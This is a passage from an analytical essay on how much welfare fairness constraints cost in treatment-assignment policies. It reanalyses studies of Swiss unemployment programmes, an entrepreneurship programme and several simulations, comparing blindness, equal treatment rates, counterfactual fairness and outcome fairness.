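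Sánchez-Becerra applies the bound to an experiment in Malawi that gave parents clearer information about their children's school performance. The effect on parents' beliefs varied with the children's test scores, and the standard deviation of this variation was 40% of the standard deviation of beliefs in the control group. For the way parents divided scholarship lottery tickets between their children, the figure was 16%. Without the average effects, the bound would be half of these figures, or 20% and 8%. With the average effects included, targeting could add at most 7.9% and 7.4%. Effects on beliefs varied much more, but their average was also much larger, so the maximum gain from targeting was similarly small for both outcomes.

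Variation in effects is therefore not enough to make individual choice valuable. *Can the potential benefit of individualizing treatment be assessed* (2022) makes this point about an ideal rule based on both potential outcomes of every patient. When the average effect is far from zero, even this rule may give everyone the same treatment although effects differ between patients.

The ceiling also depends on what the records contain. Sánchez-Becerra shows that adding covariates can raise but never lower the variance in effects that the records explain. The same is true of the targeting gain, since a decision maker can ignore the added covariates. In a study with few covariates, fairness constraints may appear to reduce welfare only slightly, but only because the records barely distinguish one person from another.

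### Unemployment programmes in Switzerland

The Swiss study by Bearth and colleagues, published in September 2025, shows how the ceiling works in real data. It covers 64,262 people in the German-speaking cantons, aged 24 to 55, who registered as unemployed in 2003. It excludes people who found work before a programme could have started. The outcome is the number of months employed in the 31 months after the programme started. The sensitive attributes are sex and nationality, which together define four groups.

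The options for each person were a vocational course, a computer course, a language course, an employment programme, job search assistance or no programme. The researchers used 40% of the sample to train a causal forest, a machine-learning method, which they used to predict each person's outcome under every option. They fitted policy trees on another 40% and evaluated them on the rest, which came to 11,860 people after removing those without comparable people in every programme. The trees had three levels of splits and could use age, past earnings and whether the person had a degree. One version could also use sex and nationality.

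To make the trees fairer, the researchers replaced each covariate with the person's rank within their own group, which gives it the same distribution in all four groups. Many people tie on a yes-or-no characteristic such as having a degree, so the method ranks them at random. When it translates the finished tree back into the original units, some splits become lotteries, where 80% of the people exactly at a threshold might go one way and 20% the other.

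| Policy | Average months employed | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers' actual assignments | 14.528 | 0.065 |
| Everyone in computer courses | 17.873 | 0 |
| Tree that uses sex and nationality | 17.909 | 0.459 |
| Tree without sex and nationality | 17.882 | 0.266 |
| Four versions of the tree with adjusted covariates | 17.882–17.884 | 0.077–0.090 |
| Unrestricted rule | 18.174 | 0.097 |
| Unrestricted rule with adjusted predictions | 18.152 | 0.028 |

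Cramér's V measures how strongly the assigned programme depends on the group. It is zero if every group has the same mix of programmes and one if the dependence is as strong as possible. The calculation starts from the chi-squared statistic, which compares the number of people from each group in each programme with the number expected under independence. Dividing this statistic by the sample size and by one less than the number of groups or programmes (whichever is smaller), then taking the square root, gives V.

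All the trees assign people only to vocational or computer courses. With two programmes, V equals the standard deviation of the groups' shares in vocational courses divided by √(r(1 − r)), where r is the overall share, so V can be converted into percentage points. In the tree that uses sex and nationality, a group's share typically differs from the overall share by 18 points. Leaving those attributes out reduces the difference only to 8.5 points, because other covariates still act as proxies for them. Adjusting the covariates reduces it to about 3 points. The tree that Bearth and colleagues prefer has a V of 0.077 and a simpler version has 0.087, but in percentage points the two are practically the same.

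The adjusted trees are fairer but not exactly fair, and a statistical test still rejects independence. Even so, exact fairness would reduce welfare by at most 0.036 months, or about one day, relative to the tree that uses sex and nationality, because sending everyone to a computer course equalises the rates perfectly and gives 17.873 months.

Most of the improvement over the caseworkers can be achieved without choosing individually. Putting everyone in a computer course adds 3.345 months to the caseworkers' average, and the best tree adds only another 0.036. The unrestricted rule sends 37% of people to vocational courses, but these are close substitutes for computer courses. The published values imply that people for whom another option is better lose only about 0.8 months on average if they take a computer course instead.

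### How the denominator changes the reading

Adjusting the covariates lowers the value by 0.025 to 0.027 months compared with the tree that uses sex and nationality. This is about 0.15% of the total value but 70–75% of the tree's targeting gain. Bearth and colleagues conclude that the loss from fairness is relatively small. That is right if the question is how long people work, but the loss is large if the question is how much of the tree's benefit remains.

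The measured loss also depends on which tree is the baseline. The whole loss appears when the tree stops using sex and nationality, and equalising the covariates afterwards causes no further measurable loss. Bearth and colleagues use the tree without these attributes as the baseline for their main comparison, so that comparison leaves out the loss.

For the unrestricted rule, the loss of 0.022 months is only about 7% of the targeting gain of 0.301 months. But this gain is probably overestimated, because the same predictions are used to choose each person's programme and to measure its value. The rule gives everyone the programme with the highest predicted outcome, so, as the researchers point out, nobody could gain relative to it. If a prediction is too high by chance, the rule is more likely to select that programme, and the error counts as a benefit.

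Bearth and colleagues repeated the analysis for two later periods. Programmes often reduce employment at first because people on a course have less time to look for work. This seems to affect vocational courses more, and the trees assign people to them much more often when the outcome excludes the first year. The two right-hand columns below are calculated from the published values.

| Months after programme start | Everyone in computer courses | Tree that uses sex and nationality | Trees with adjusted covariates | Cost as share of total value | Cost as share of the tree's targeting gain |
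|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–31 | 17.873 | 17.909 | 17.882–17.884 | 0.14–0.15% | 69–75% |
| 13–24 | 7.734 | 7.795 | 7.776–7.778 | 0.22–0.24% | 28–31% |
| 20–31 | 7.756 | 7.878 | 7.860–7.863 | 0.19–0.23% | 12–15% |

The welfare loss from fairness is a larger share of total value in the later periods, but a much smaller share of the targeting gain. The loss in months falls by roughly a third, while total value falls by more than half because each later period has only 12 months in which people can work. The tree's targeting gain rises from 0.036 months to 0.061 and then 0.122.

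All of these differences are small, and the results tables give no standard errors. For the comparison between the preferred fair tree and the tree without sex and nationality, the standard error would be at least about 0.004 months, because even if every prediction were exact, chance would still affect who ended up in the evaluation sample. The gap between 17.882 and 17.884 is therefore no reason to prefer one tree to another.

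### Who gains and who loses

Individual outcomes can change even when the average change is near zero. Bearth and colleagues compared each person's predicted outcome under these two trees and sorted people into clusters with similar changes.

| Cluster | People | Average change (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong loss | 185 | −2.16 |
| Moderate loss | 392 | −1.00 |
| No change | 10,688 | 0.00 |
| Moderate gain | 399 | +0.93 |
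| Strong gain | 196 | +1.97 |

About 5% of people lose and 5% gain. Those who lose give up 1.4 months on average, or 0.067 months per person across the whole sample. These gross losses are almost twice the tree's targeting gain, but similar gains for other people cancel them out.

The affected people are about 42 years old on average, compared with 36 for the rest, and earned roughly 26,000 to 28,000 francs before unemployment, compared with 44,000 for the rest. So most of the reallocation is among people with a weak position in the labour market. Those who lose most are more likely than those who gain most to have a degree, live in a big city and be Swiss.

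### When places are limited

The Swiss simulation puts 100% of people in programmes. Caseworkers actually placed 25.5% in one, and only 1.4% in a computer course, so enrolling everyone in a computer course would take about 70 times as many places. Bearth and colleagues left out budgets and capacity to isolate the effects of fairness and interpretability, but this also allows the uniform policy that keeps the welfare loss from fairness so low.

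If only a share b of people can receive the treatment, the decision maker can no longer treat everyone. Imai and Li (2019), in *Experimental Evaluation of Individualized Treatment Rules*, therefore compare a policy with a lottery that treats the same share of people at random. A lottery is blind and treats groups at equal rates, and Nilforoshan and colleagues note that it also satisfies counterfactual fairness. The ceiling therefore still applies, with the lottery in place of the uniform treatment. If the treatment helps on average and the places run out, the targeting gain becomes

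b × (average effect among those the best policy treats − average effect in the population).

The targeting gain can be large even when the treatment harms nobody, if places are limited. Suppose a course adds between one and two months of work for women and between two and three for men, with effects spread evenly and equal numbers of each sex. Without a limit, the best policy is to enrol everyone, and both the targeting gain and the loss from equal treatment rates are zero. If there are places for only a quarter of the population, the best policy is to give them all to the men who benefit most. Their average effect is 2.75 months, compared with 2 under a lottery, so the targeting gain is 0.19 months per person in the population. Under equal rates, the best policy is to admit the quarter of each sex who benefit most, which lowers the average effect among participants to 2.375 months. This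 lowers welfare by 0.09 months per person in the population, half of the targeting gain.

Policies that treat different numbers of people are also hard to compare. Imai and Li describe a rule that treats 80% of people and achieves a better average outcome than one that treats 20%, but a worse one than treating 80% chosen at random. If a fair policy treats fewer people than the unrestricted one, that difference may account for part of the measured welfare loss.

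*From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods* (Zezulka and Genin, 2024) uses the same Swiss records but keeps the actual size of each programme. The outcome is long-term unemployment, defined as a further 12 months without work. Vocational and computer courses each reduced this risk by about 11 percentage points on average, while job search and employment programmes increased it. The paper ranks people by predicted risk and assigns them in that order until the places run out. Each person receives either the most effective programme that still has room or a random one.

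With the actual programme sizes, choosing the most effective programme reduced long-term unemployment by about 1.5 percentage points compared with random choice. With five times as many places, the reduction was 3.7 points, because the most effective programmes were also the smallest. Extra capacity would make individual choice less useful only once the best programme had room for nearly everyone, which would take far more than five times as many places.

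Zezulka and Genin also tested fairness constraints on the risk predictions that determine the queue. One constraint required the predictions to identify the same share of future long-term unemployed among women and men. When the highest-risk people went first and each received the most effective available programme, this constraint raised women's long-term unemployment from 40.4% to 40.9% and lowered men's from 37.2% to 36.8%. Women make up about 44% of the sample, so the changes again cancel out and the overall rate stays at 38.6%. A queue ordered by risk does not maximise employment even without the constraint, so the unchanged rate does not show that fairness requires no loss of welfare.

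### A training programme for entrepreneurs

Bian and colleagues arrived at the uniform policy unintentionally. They analysed data on 335 North American undergraduates who had applied to an entrepreneurship programme, 27% of them women. The decision was whether to admit an applicant, and the outcome was whether the applicant worked in the start-up sector soon afterwards. Besides sex, the records contained the interview score, earlier entrepreneurial activity and the rank of the applicant's school.

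The estimated best policy admitted everyone, which made it perfectly fair in its actions, so there was no conflict between action fairness and welfare to study. The researchers then limited admissions to 179, the number the programme had actually admitted, noting that many real programmes have limited resources.

The limit raised action unfairness from zero, when everyone was admitted, to 0.68 under the best policy with the limit. Action unfairness is the average squared difference between the admission probabilities of a woman and a man with the same covariates. For yes-or-no decisions, this is the share of applicants whose decision would change if only their sex changed.

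| Method, with at most 179 admissions | Estimated share in start-up work | Action unfairness | Outcome unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness requirement | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Method of Bian and colleagues | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Action fairness only | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Outcome fairness only | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

These figures use blindness and the matching person-level definition of outcome fairness. Under counterfactual fairness, the values are 0.23 with no fairness requirement, 0.22 for the researchers' method, and 0.16 and 0.18 for the methods that enforce only one requirement.

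The drop from 0.23 to 0.15 is an upper estimate of the value lost to exact blindness. Bian and colleagues describe the single-requirement methods as giving priority to one fairness criterion, so these methods may overlook a policy that is just as fair and has a higher value. The drop of 0.01 under the researchers' own method is not a lower estimate, because that policy would still treat 9% of applicants differently if their sex changed. With 335 applicants, an average of 0.23 has a standard error of about 0.02, so a loss as small as 0.01 could be due to chance.

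## When other covariates reveal the sensitive attribute

Forbidding a policy to use the sensitive attribute changes little if the other records reveal it. In the invented job centre, sending women to vocational training and men to computer courses gave an average of 23 months in work, half a month more than sending everyone to the same programme. Suppose the centre may not use sex but can guess it from each person's last occupation, correctly for 95% of women and 95% of men. If it sends everyone it guesses is a woman to vocational training and everyone else to a computer course, the average is 22.95 months. The ban on using sex then lowers the average by 0.05 months instead of 0.5, but 95% of women and only 5% of men still go to vocational training.

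Equal treatment rates still cost half a month, whatever else the centre knows.

### What it costs to leave the attribute out

Blindness lowers welfare only where the treatment helps one group and harms the other at the same covariates. A blind policy then has to be wrong about one of the groups, and the best it can do is to choose the cheaper mistake. If q(x) is the share of people with covariates x who belong to group 1, then

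cost of blindness = E[min{q(X)·|τ(X, 1)|, (1 − q(X))·|τ(X, 0)|}],

where people count as zero if the effects for the two groups at their covariates have the same sign. The cost can therefore be low because the groups rarely need different decisions at the same covariates, or because q(x) is close to zero or one wherever they do. In the second case, almost everyone with those covariates belongs to the same group, and hardly anyone gets the wrong decision.

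Frauen and colleagues illustrate the formula with an example about student loans. Half of the students have high grades, and women make up 20% of students at both grade levels. A loan raises the outcome (a score for the change in salary) by 1 for men with high grades, lowers it by 2 for women with high grades and lowers it by 1 for everyone else. The best policy lends only to men with high grades and gains 0.4 per student. The best blind policy lends to everyone with high grades and gains 0.2, so blindness halves the gain. Grades reveal nothing about sex here, so the blind policy lends to half of the men and half of the women.

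If women instead make up 4% of students with high grades and 36% of those with low grades, the best policy gains 0.48 and the best blind policy gains 0.44, so blindness reduces the gain by only 8%. But the blind policy lends to 60% of men and 10% of women. Requiring equal treatment rates reduces the gain by a quarter in both versions of the example.

In the second version, leaving out the sensitive attribute therefore reduces welfare only slightly and fails to equalise anything, because other variables can act as proxies for the missing one. Frauen and colleagues call the approach naive for this reason.

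### The simulation of Bian and colleagues

The simulation in the January 2026 paper by Bian and colleagues has covariates that partly reveal the sensitive attribute. Its equations are:

- S is 1 with probability 0.35 and 0 otherwise.
- X₁ = 0.45·S + noise, and X₂ = 0.85·S + noise.
- The outcome without treatment is 1.5·S + 0.9·X₁ + 0.8·X₂ + noise.
- The treatment effect is 1 − 0.8·S − 0.5·X₁ − 0.5·X₂.

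All noise terms are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. In each of 100 repetitions, the researchers learned linear rules from 200 people and evaluated them on 5,000 others. Their own method looks for policies with the best combinations of action and outcome fairness, within a small tolerance, then picks the one with the highest estimated value.

They report that under blindness this policy had a value comparable to the best unrestricted policy's and was much fairer in both actions and outcomes. They conclude that the method balances the three goals "without compromising overall welfare or revenue". The simulated values appear only in figures, so readers cannot tell from the text how large the loss was. But the equations determine the true value of any policy, so one can calculate how much value a policy loses in this population by meeting each fairness requirement exactly.

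Treating nobody gives an average outcome of 0.905. The treatment effect is normally distributed in each group with a standard deviation of 0.71, and its mean is 1 in group 0 and −0.45 in group 1. If a group's effects have mean m and standard deviation σ, treating exactly those who benefit gains

m·Φ(m/σ) + σ·φ(m/σ)

per member, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density. This comes to 1.025 in group 0 and 0.112 in group 1. Weighted by the sizes of the groups, the gain is 0.706. The table gives the results of the same kind of calculation for the fairness requirements.

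| Policy | Gain over treating nobody | Treated in group 0 | Treated in group 1 | Cost as share of total value | Cost as share of gain | Cost as share of targeting gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy | 0.706 | 92% | 26% | – | – | – |
| Best blind linear rule | 0.674 | 82% | 49% | 2% | 4% | 15% |
| Best with equal treatment rates | 0.594 | 76% | 76% | 7% | 16% | 52% |
| Best with counterfactual fairness | 0.594 | 76% | 76% | 7% | 16% | 52% |
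| Best linear rule on X that is independent of S | 0.493 | 99% | 99% | 13% | 30% | 99.7% |
| Treat everyone | 0.4925 | 100% | 100% | 13% | 30% | 100% |

The cost of action fairness in this one population can thus be 4%, 16% or 30% of the gain, depending on the definition.

The cut-offs explain the differences. The best policy treats members of group 0 when X₁ + X₂ is below 2 and members of group 1 when it is below 0.4. A blind rule must use one cut-off for both groups, and the best one is about 1.28. The best blind rule also gives slightly more weight to X₂ than to X₁ because X₂ predicts S better, although both covariates have the same influence on the treatment effect.

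With equal treatment rates, the cut-offs are 0.985 for group 0 and 2.285 for group 1, so the group that had the stricter cut-off now has the more lenient one. Only 26% of group 1 benefit from the treatment but 76% receive it, so half of the group receives a treatment that harms them. Counterfactual fairness leads to the same rule. Moving a person from group 0 to group 1 would raise X₁ + X₂ by 1.3, which is the difference between the two cut-offs, so nobody's decision would change.

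The fifth row shows the double demand of Frauen and colleagues, restricted to linear rules. Such a rule can use only one combination of covariates, 0.85·X₁ − 0.45·X₂, which explains about 9% of the variation in effects within each group. The best rule based on it treats 99% of people and gains 0.0006 more than treating everyone. A non-linear rule could do somewhat better, but Bian and colleagues use linear rules throughout.

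The paper's description of the values as "comparable" is plausible for blindness. The best policy has a value of 1.610, and an exactly blind linear rule can reach at most 1.579, a loss of 2% of total value that is hard to see in a figure. Narrowing the gap in outcomes as well can only lower the value further. For counterfactual fairness, the ceiling is 1.499, so a policy with a value much closer to 1.610 would have to be using the tolerance.

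### Making the covariates more revealing

The link between X and S does not seem to explain why blindness reduces the gain so little in this design. Setting the shifts of 0.45 and 0.85 to zero means that X reveals nothing about S, and blindness then reduces the gain by 3.4% instead of 4.4%.

The next table shows the results when both shifts are multiplied by 0, 1 and 3 and the rest of the design stays the same. The second column measures how well X predicts S, as the probability that the best score for guessing S from X is higher for a random member of group 1 than for a random member of group 0. A value of 50% means that X gives no information about S.

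| Shifts multiplied by | How well X predicts S | Best policy treats (groups 0 and 1) | Best blind linear rule treats | Cost of blindness | Cost of equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 92% and 61% | 85% and 85% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 75% | 92% and 26% | 82% and 49% | 4.4% | 16% |
| 3 | 98% | 92% and 1% | 88% and 5% | at most 1.4% | 55% |

The welfare losses are shares of the gain over treating nobody. When the shifts are zero, both requirements lead to the same policy. When the shifts are three times as large as in the paper, requiring equal treatment rates reduces welfare by about 40 times as much as requiring blindness.

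Requiring equal treatment rates and hiding S from the policy affect welfare differently because they involve different parts of the gap between the groups. The average treatment effect in group 1 is lower by 0.8 because S enters the effect directly, and by a further 0.65 because S raises X₁ and X₂, which also lower the effect. Equalizing treatment rates means overcoming the whole difference of 1.45. Tripling the shifts in X₁ and X₂ increases that difference to 2.75, so the best policy's treatment rates move further apart and equalizing them loses more welfare. A blind policy can respond fully to the part that runs through X, so it loses only the welfare that depends on the direct 0.8.

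How much a blind rule loses depends on how many people are in the range where that 0.8 matters. When X₁ + X₂ is between 0.4 and 2, the treatment helps members of group 0 and harms members of group 1. Outside this range, both groups need the same decision. With no shifts, 31% of each group is in the range. The original shifts raise group 1's share to 43%, which is why the loss from blindness rises at first. Tripling the shifts moves most of group 1 past the range, leaving only 8% in it. Nearly everyone in the range then belongs to group 0, so a blind rule can treat most of them and seldom be wrong.

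Multiplying the shifts changes the treatment effects as well as the information about S. We can separate these effects by keeping the original design and adding one record, perhaps a first name, that has no influence on anyone's outcome but matches S for 90% of people in each group. The loss from blindness falls from 4.4% to at most 1.8% of the gain. The blind policy now treats about 88% of group 0 and 36% of group 1, which widens the gap in treatment rates from 33 to 52 percentage points. If the record always matched S, the loss would be zero and the gap would be 66 points, as under the best policy. The loss from requiring equal treatment rates stays at 16% throughout, because that policy may already use S and the extra record adds no information.

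If blindness barely reduces welfare in a simulation, the groups may need the same decisions at the same covariates, or they may need different decisions that the policy can still make through proxies. Reporting how well X predicts S in the range where the groups' treatment effects have opposite signs would distinguish the two cases. Comparing the blind policy's treatment rates with those of the best policy would not fully distinguish them, because the rates can be unequal in the first case too.

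### When the whole effect runs through a proxy

In Kim and Zubizarreta's simulation, the best policy treats everyone with X₂ above zero, so excluding the sensitive attribute S does not reduce welfare. That policy still treats 84% of group 1 and 16% of group 0.

Under the distribution stated in the paper, the best policy treats 16% of group 0, and group 0 makes up 84% of the untreated. The paper prints different figures. The text gives fewer than 5% and more than 90%, and the figure caption gives 7% and 95%. The paper's illustration uses a random sample of 100 people, so some deviation is expected, but the treated share of group 0 would fall below 5% in only about one in a hundred such samples. The disparity is large under all of these figures.

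Kim and Zubizarreta remark that someone who saw these results would be inclined to think S was the source of the differences in effects. The calculation shows how easy that mistake would be to make. The rule "X₂ is above zero" is also the best way to guess S from X₂, and it is right for 84% of people. S is in turn a good proxy for X₂, so a policy that used only S and treated all of group 1 would gain 1.00 over treating nobody, compared with 1.05 for the best policy.

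Knowing that a covariate is a proxy is therefore not enough to decide whether to remove it. An occupation might matter only because it reveals a person's sex, but X₂ is also the only variable that determines who benefits. If a decision maker removed X₂ because of its link to S, only X₁ would remain, and X₁ does not predict the effect. Since the average effect in the population is zero, the entire gain of 1.05 would disappear. Requiring equal treatment rates lets the policy keep X₂ and reduces welfare by only 0.048.

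Deleting a proxy can also reduce welfare more than requiring equal treatment rates would, without making the rates equal. In the design of Bian and colleagues, X₂ reveals more about S than X₁ does. If the decision maker leaves out both S and X₂, the best rule based on X₁ alone gains 0.574, less than the 0.594 available with equal treatment rates. That rule still treats 83% of group 0 and 69% of group 1, because X₁ is also linked to S.

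### When leaving out the attribute widens the gap

So far, blindness has either preserved or narrowed the gap in treatment rates that the best policy already had, but it can also widen that gap. Ascarza and Israeli (2022), in *Eliminating Unintended Bias in Personalized Policies Using Bias-Eliminating Adapted Trees (BEAT)*, study this problem in marketing and other settings where firms target people individually. They warn that removing protected attributes from a database does not prevent disproportionate targeting, because other characteristics are still correlated with those attributes. Removing them often makes the problem undetectable, since nobody can compare groups that the records no longer identify, and sometimes increases the bias.

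A small change to the simulation of Bian and colleagues shows how excluding the sensitive attribute S can widen the gap in treatment rates. In the changed version, membership of group 1 raises the treatment effect by 0.65 instead of lowering it by 0.8. This exactly offsets the 0.65 that the group loses through its higher covariates, so effects have the same distribution in both groups. The best policy treats 92% of each group, using a more lenient cut-off for group 1. A policy that can't use S has to apply one cut-off to everyone, and the best linear rule of this kind treats 98% of group 0 and 87% of group 1. Excluding S therefore reduces the gain by 0.9% and creates a gap of 11 percentage points where there was none, while requiring equal treatment rates or counterfactual fairness doesn't reduce the gain.

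The same thing can happen with an admissions test that understates the ability of one group. A college can correct for this only if it takes each applicant's group into account.

Ascarza and Israeli propose a method called BEAT as an alternative to deletion. It builds on generalized random forests, which combine many decision trees to estimate how treatment effects vary between people, but it uses only the variation unrelated to the protected attributes. They aim to keep some of the value of targeting while allocating resources evenly across groups and treating similar individuals alike. They tested BEAT in simulations and in an online experiment with 3,146 participants.

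Frauen and colleagues pursue a similar aim with three neural networks. The first turns the covariates into a summary of each person, the second predicts the outcome from that summary, and the third predicts S from it. Training adjusts the first network so that the second predicts well and the third predicts poorly. The summary should therefore keep information that helps predict the outcome, but not information that identifies the group. The policy then takes only the summary as input.

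In their simulated lending data, the resulting policies had values of 1.01 to 1.02, close to the 1.03 of the oracle that meets the requirement exactly. They did not remove the disparity completely. On the paper's measure of action unfairness, the unrestricted policy scored 2.42, the learned policies 0.21 to 0.24 and the oracle zero. (The paper defines this measure as an average difference between two probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, so the scores must be on another scale. Their ratio suggests that about nine-tenths of the disparity was gone.)

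How much such methods can preserve depends on how much of the variation useful for targeting is unrelated to S, and better algorithms cannot change that. In the original design of Bian and colleagues, a linear rule based on the linear combination of covariates that is unrelated to S loses 99.7% of the targeting gain. Suppose instead that S shifted only X₂, by just enough for the covariates together to predict S as well as before. X₁ would then be unrelated to S, and a rule that used only X₁ would keep about a fifth of the targeting gain. In the example of Kim and Zubizarreta, the variation in X₁ that is unrelated to S has no value. The simulated welfare loss from such methods can therefore be small or large depending on which covariates the designer lets S affect, even if the strength of the link between X and S stays the same.

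### Equal rates for groups, unequal treatment for similar people

A policy that ignores S can still treat groups at very different rates, and equalizing those rates can still leave people with the same covariates treated differently because of their group. In Bian and colleagues' design, 35% of people would get a different decision under the best policy if only their recorded S changed, compared with 24% under the best policy with equal treatment rates. These 24% are the people whose X₁ + X₂ lies between 0.985 and 2.285. The policy treats them if they belong to group 1 but not if they belong to group 0.

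Yang, Xiao and Mazaheri (2026), in *Masked Unfairness*, call a related pattern causal masking. If a regulator checks only whether the protected attribute affects decisions on average, after adjusting for the covariates, a decision maker can pass by favouring one group in some places and the other elsewhere.

Their example is a university with two departments, which admits 10% of its applicants and wants as many of them as possible to graduate. In the first department, half of the applicants from each group would graduate. In the second, all majority applicants would graduate but only a quarter of minority applicants. The masking policy admits all majority applicants and no minority applicants to the second department. To balance this, it admits half of the minority applicants and no majority applicants to the first. The adjusted average effect of group membership on admission is then zero,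 and the example's numbers also imply that both groups have an overall admission rate of 10%. Five in six of those admitted graduate, compared with at most half under a policy that treats the two groups alike within each department.

A check of overall rates would find nothing wrong here, although the two groups face different odds in every department. The extra graduates come entirely from this unequal treatment. Yang and colleagues prove that masking brings no advantage if the covariates are unrelated to group membership and, within each group, unrelated to success. If either link exists, masking brings some advantage for almost every set of probabilities.

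Masking is also hard to detect from decisions alone. A regulator can test the average effect on the whole sample, but finding unequal treatment of similar people requires comparing groups within every combination of covariates. As the number of combinations grows, each contains fewer people. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators examine the decision rule itself. This is easy in a simulation, because the researcher has the rule and can change S for each simulated person while holding X fixed. Reporting how this changes their treatment, along with the treatment rate in each group, would show both kinds of disparity, including the one that the chosen fairness requirement does not address.

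## When the group that is worse off also gains most from treatment

Outcome fairness concerns how each group fares, so its cost depends on which group starts behind and which gains more from treatment. Suppose women average 16 months in work without a course and men average 20. The course adds three months for every woman and one month for every man. Enrolling everyone gives the highest overall average. It also halves the gap from four months to two, because women then average 19 months and men 21. If men gained three months and women one, the same policy would widen the gap to six months.

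Welfare and outcome fairness align in the first case because the group with the lower baseline has the larger treatment effects. The gap under the best policy equals the gap without treatment, minus the worse-off group's average gain, plus the better-off group's average gain. The best policy doesn't treat people whom the treatment would harm, so negative effects count as zero in these averages.

Even with alignment, an outcome fairness requirement reduces welfare if it is too strict. In the example, allowing a gap of up to two months leaves the overall average at 20 months, but allowing only one month lowers it to 19.5. Women can't average more than 19 months, so the job centre has to keep men out of the course until the men's average falls to 20, and no woman is better off as a result. The centre can't reduce the gap below one month, because it can't make men do worse than they would without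 the course.

When the policy may use S and places are unlimited, the gap can be narrowed beyond what the best policy achieves only by lowering the better-off group's welfare. Narrowing it by a further δ lowers overall welfare by δ times that group's share of the population. Every step of the same size therefore causes the same loss, whereas the first steps towards equal treatment rates usually cause almost none.

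### Alignment in a simulated population

In the simulation of Bian and colleagues, whose equations appear in the previous section, group 0 is worse off and gains more from treatment. The table gives the exact averages that the equations imply.

| Policy | Group 0 | Group 1 | Gap | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0.00 | 2.59 | 2.59 | 0.90 |
| Best policy | 1.03 | 2.70 | 1.67 | 1.61 |
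| Best blind linear rule | 1.00 | 2.64 | 1.64 | 1.58 |
| Best with equal treatment rates | 0.98 | 2.47 | 1.49 | 1.50 |
| Treat everyone | 1.00 | 2.14 | 1.14 | 1.40 |
| Smallest possible gap | 1.03 | 2.02 | 1.00 | 1.37 |

Maximising welfare without any fairness requirement closes about a third of the gap between the groups, because group 0, which is worse off, gains 1.03 on average and group 1 gains only 0.11. Compared with no treatment, the welfare-maximising policy improves both welfare and equality.

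Once the gap is down to 1.67, group 0 has nothing more to gain, so a policy can narrow the gap further only by making group 1 worse off, which lowers overall welfare. Withholding the treatment from everyone in group 1 reduces the gap to 1.56. Reducing it further requires treating members of group 1 whom the treatment harms. The last row shows the extreme case, in which everyone in group 0 gets the better action and everyone in group 1 gets the worse one. Group 1's average is still one point higher, so no policy can equalise the two averages.

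Philosophers call a move towards equality "levelling down" when it makes some people worse off and nobody better off. The three fair policies between the best policy and the last row go further, since they give both groups lower averages than the best policy does. Their gaps are smaller only because group 1 loses more than group 0.

In this design, if two people from different groups have the same covariates, the member of group 1 can expect to do better by 1.5 if neither is treated and by 0.7 if both are. A blind policy that treats each with probability π leaves a gap of 1.5 − 0.8π, which is smallest when π is one. So among exactly blind policies, treating everyone leaves the smallest outcome gap at given covariates, but it lowers the overall value from 1.61 to 1.40, which eliminates the entire gain from targeting. It is also the only exactly blind policy that Bian and colleagues would consider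 if their method did not allow a small tolerance.

These results depend on membership of group 1 lowering the treatment effect. If it raised the effect by 0.8 instead, the best policy would widen the gap from 2.59 to 2.73, and the blind policy with the smallest gap at given covariates would treat nobody. The welfare loss from that blind policy would be 1.07, about five times the 0.21 in the original design. A low welfare loss from outcome fairness in a simulation is therefore hard to interpret without each group's baseline and gain from treatment.

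### When an outcome-fair policy exists

Bian and colleagues give exact conditions for when a policy can satisfy their person-level version of outcome fairness, which compares people with the same covariates. A policy can randomize between the two actions, so each group's expected outcome can lie anywhere between its level under the worse action and its level under the better one. An outcome-fair policy exists when the two groups' ranges overlap at every covariate value.

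Their first proposition splits this into two cases. In the first, the same action is better for both groups, and the group that does worse under it still does at least as well as either group would under the other action. In the second, the groups need different actions, and each group does better than the other under the action that suits it.

The second proposition adds blindness. A policy that is fair in both senses exists if and only if neither group is ahead under both actions. Let d₀ be group 1's lead without treatment and d₁ its lead with treatment. The policy has to treat people with probability

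π = d₀ / (d₀ − d₁),

which lies between zero and one only if the two leads have opposite signs or one of them is zero. There is then just one such policy. (If both leads are zero, the formula breaks down and every blind policy is fair in both senses, an exception to the uniqueness that the proposition asserts.)

The table applies these conditions to equal numbers of men and women who share the same covariates. All figures are invented and measure months in work. Where figures are paired, the women's average comes first.

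| Women, without and with the course | Men, without and with the course | Best policy | Best outcome-fair policy | Fair in both senses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 16 | 17 and 18 | 16, 18 | none | none |
| 10 and 16 | 14 and 18 | 16, 18 | 16, 16 | none |
| 12 and 18 | 16 and 14 | 18, 16 | 16, 16 | 15, 15 |
| 10 and 18 | 12 and 16 | 18, 16 | 16, 16 | 14, 14 |

In the first row, men do better without the course than women do with it, so no policy can equalise their outcomes. In the second, the ranges overlap between 14 and 16 months, so the centre can equalise outcomes by enrolling all the women and half of the men. No blind policy can do this, because men are ahead under either action. In the third row, the groups have opposite needs, since the course helps women and harms men. Enrolling two-thirds of the women and none of the men gives both groups 16 months.

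Wherever an outcome-fair policy exists, the best one lowers the outcome of the group with the higher maximum to the other group's maximum. It leaves no one better off than the best policy without the fairness constraint would.

Adding blindness can be much worse. In the last row, everyone gains from the course, and women, who start behind, gain most. But a policy that is fair in both senses must enrol people by coin toss. Women and men then both average 14 months, whereas enrolling everyone would give women 18 and men 16. When a doubly fair policy exists, Bian and colleagues' method automatically finds it, which they present as an advantage. But the method selects that policy however large the welfare loss, because it then has no other policy to choose from.

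Their simulation has no such policy, because group 1 leads both without treatment (by 1.5) and with it (by 0.7). Outcome fairness alone is possible only where X₁ + X₂ is at most −1 or at least 3.4, which covers about 20% of people. The counterfactual versions of the conditions also fail, because group 1 still leads in both cases, by 2.59 and 1.14, when the covariates change along with group membership.

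### Putting the worse-off group first

Max-min fairness seems to avoid levelling down, since it requires only that the average in the worse-off group be as high as possible. It also does not reduce welfare if the policy may use S and the class contains every rule, by the lemma of Frauen and colleagues mentioned earlier, because the best policy can then apply each group's own best rule.

A max-min fair policy can still be a poor one, and the lemma doesn't rule this out. In the opening example, enrolling all women and no men is also max-min fair, because women still average 19 months and remain behind, but it gives up a one-month gain for every man.

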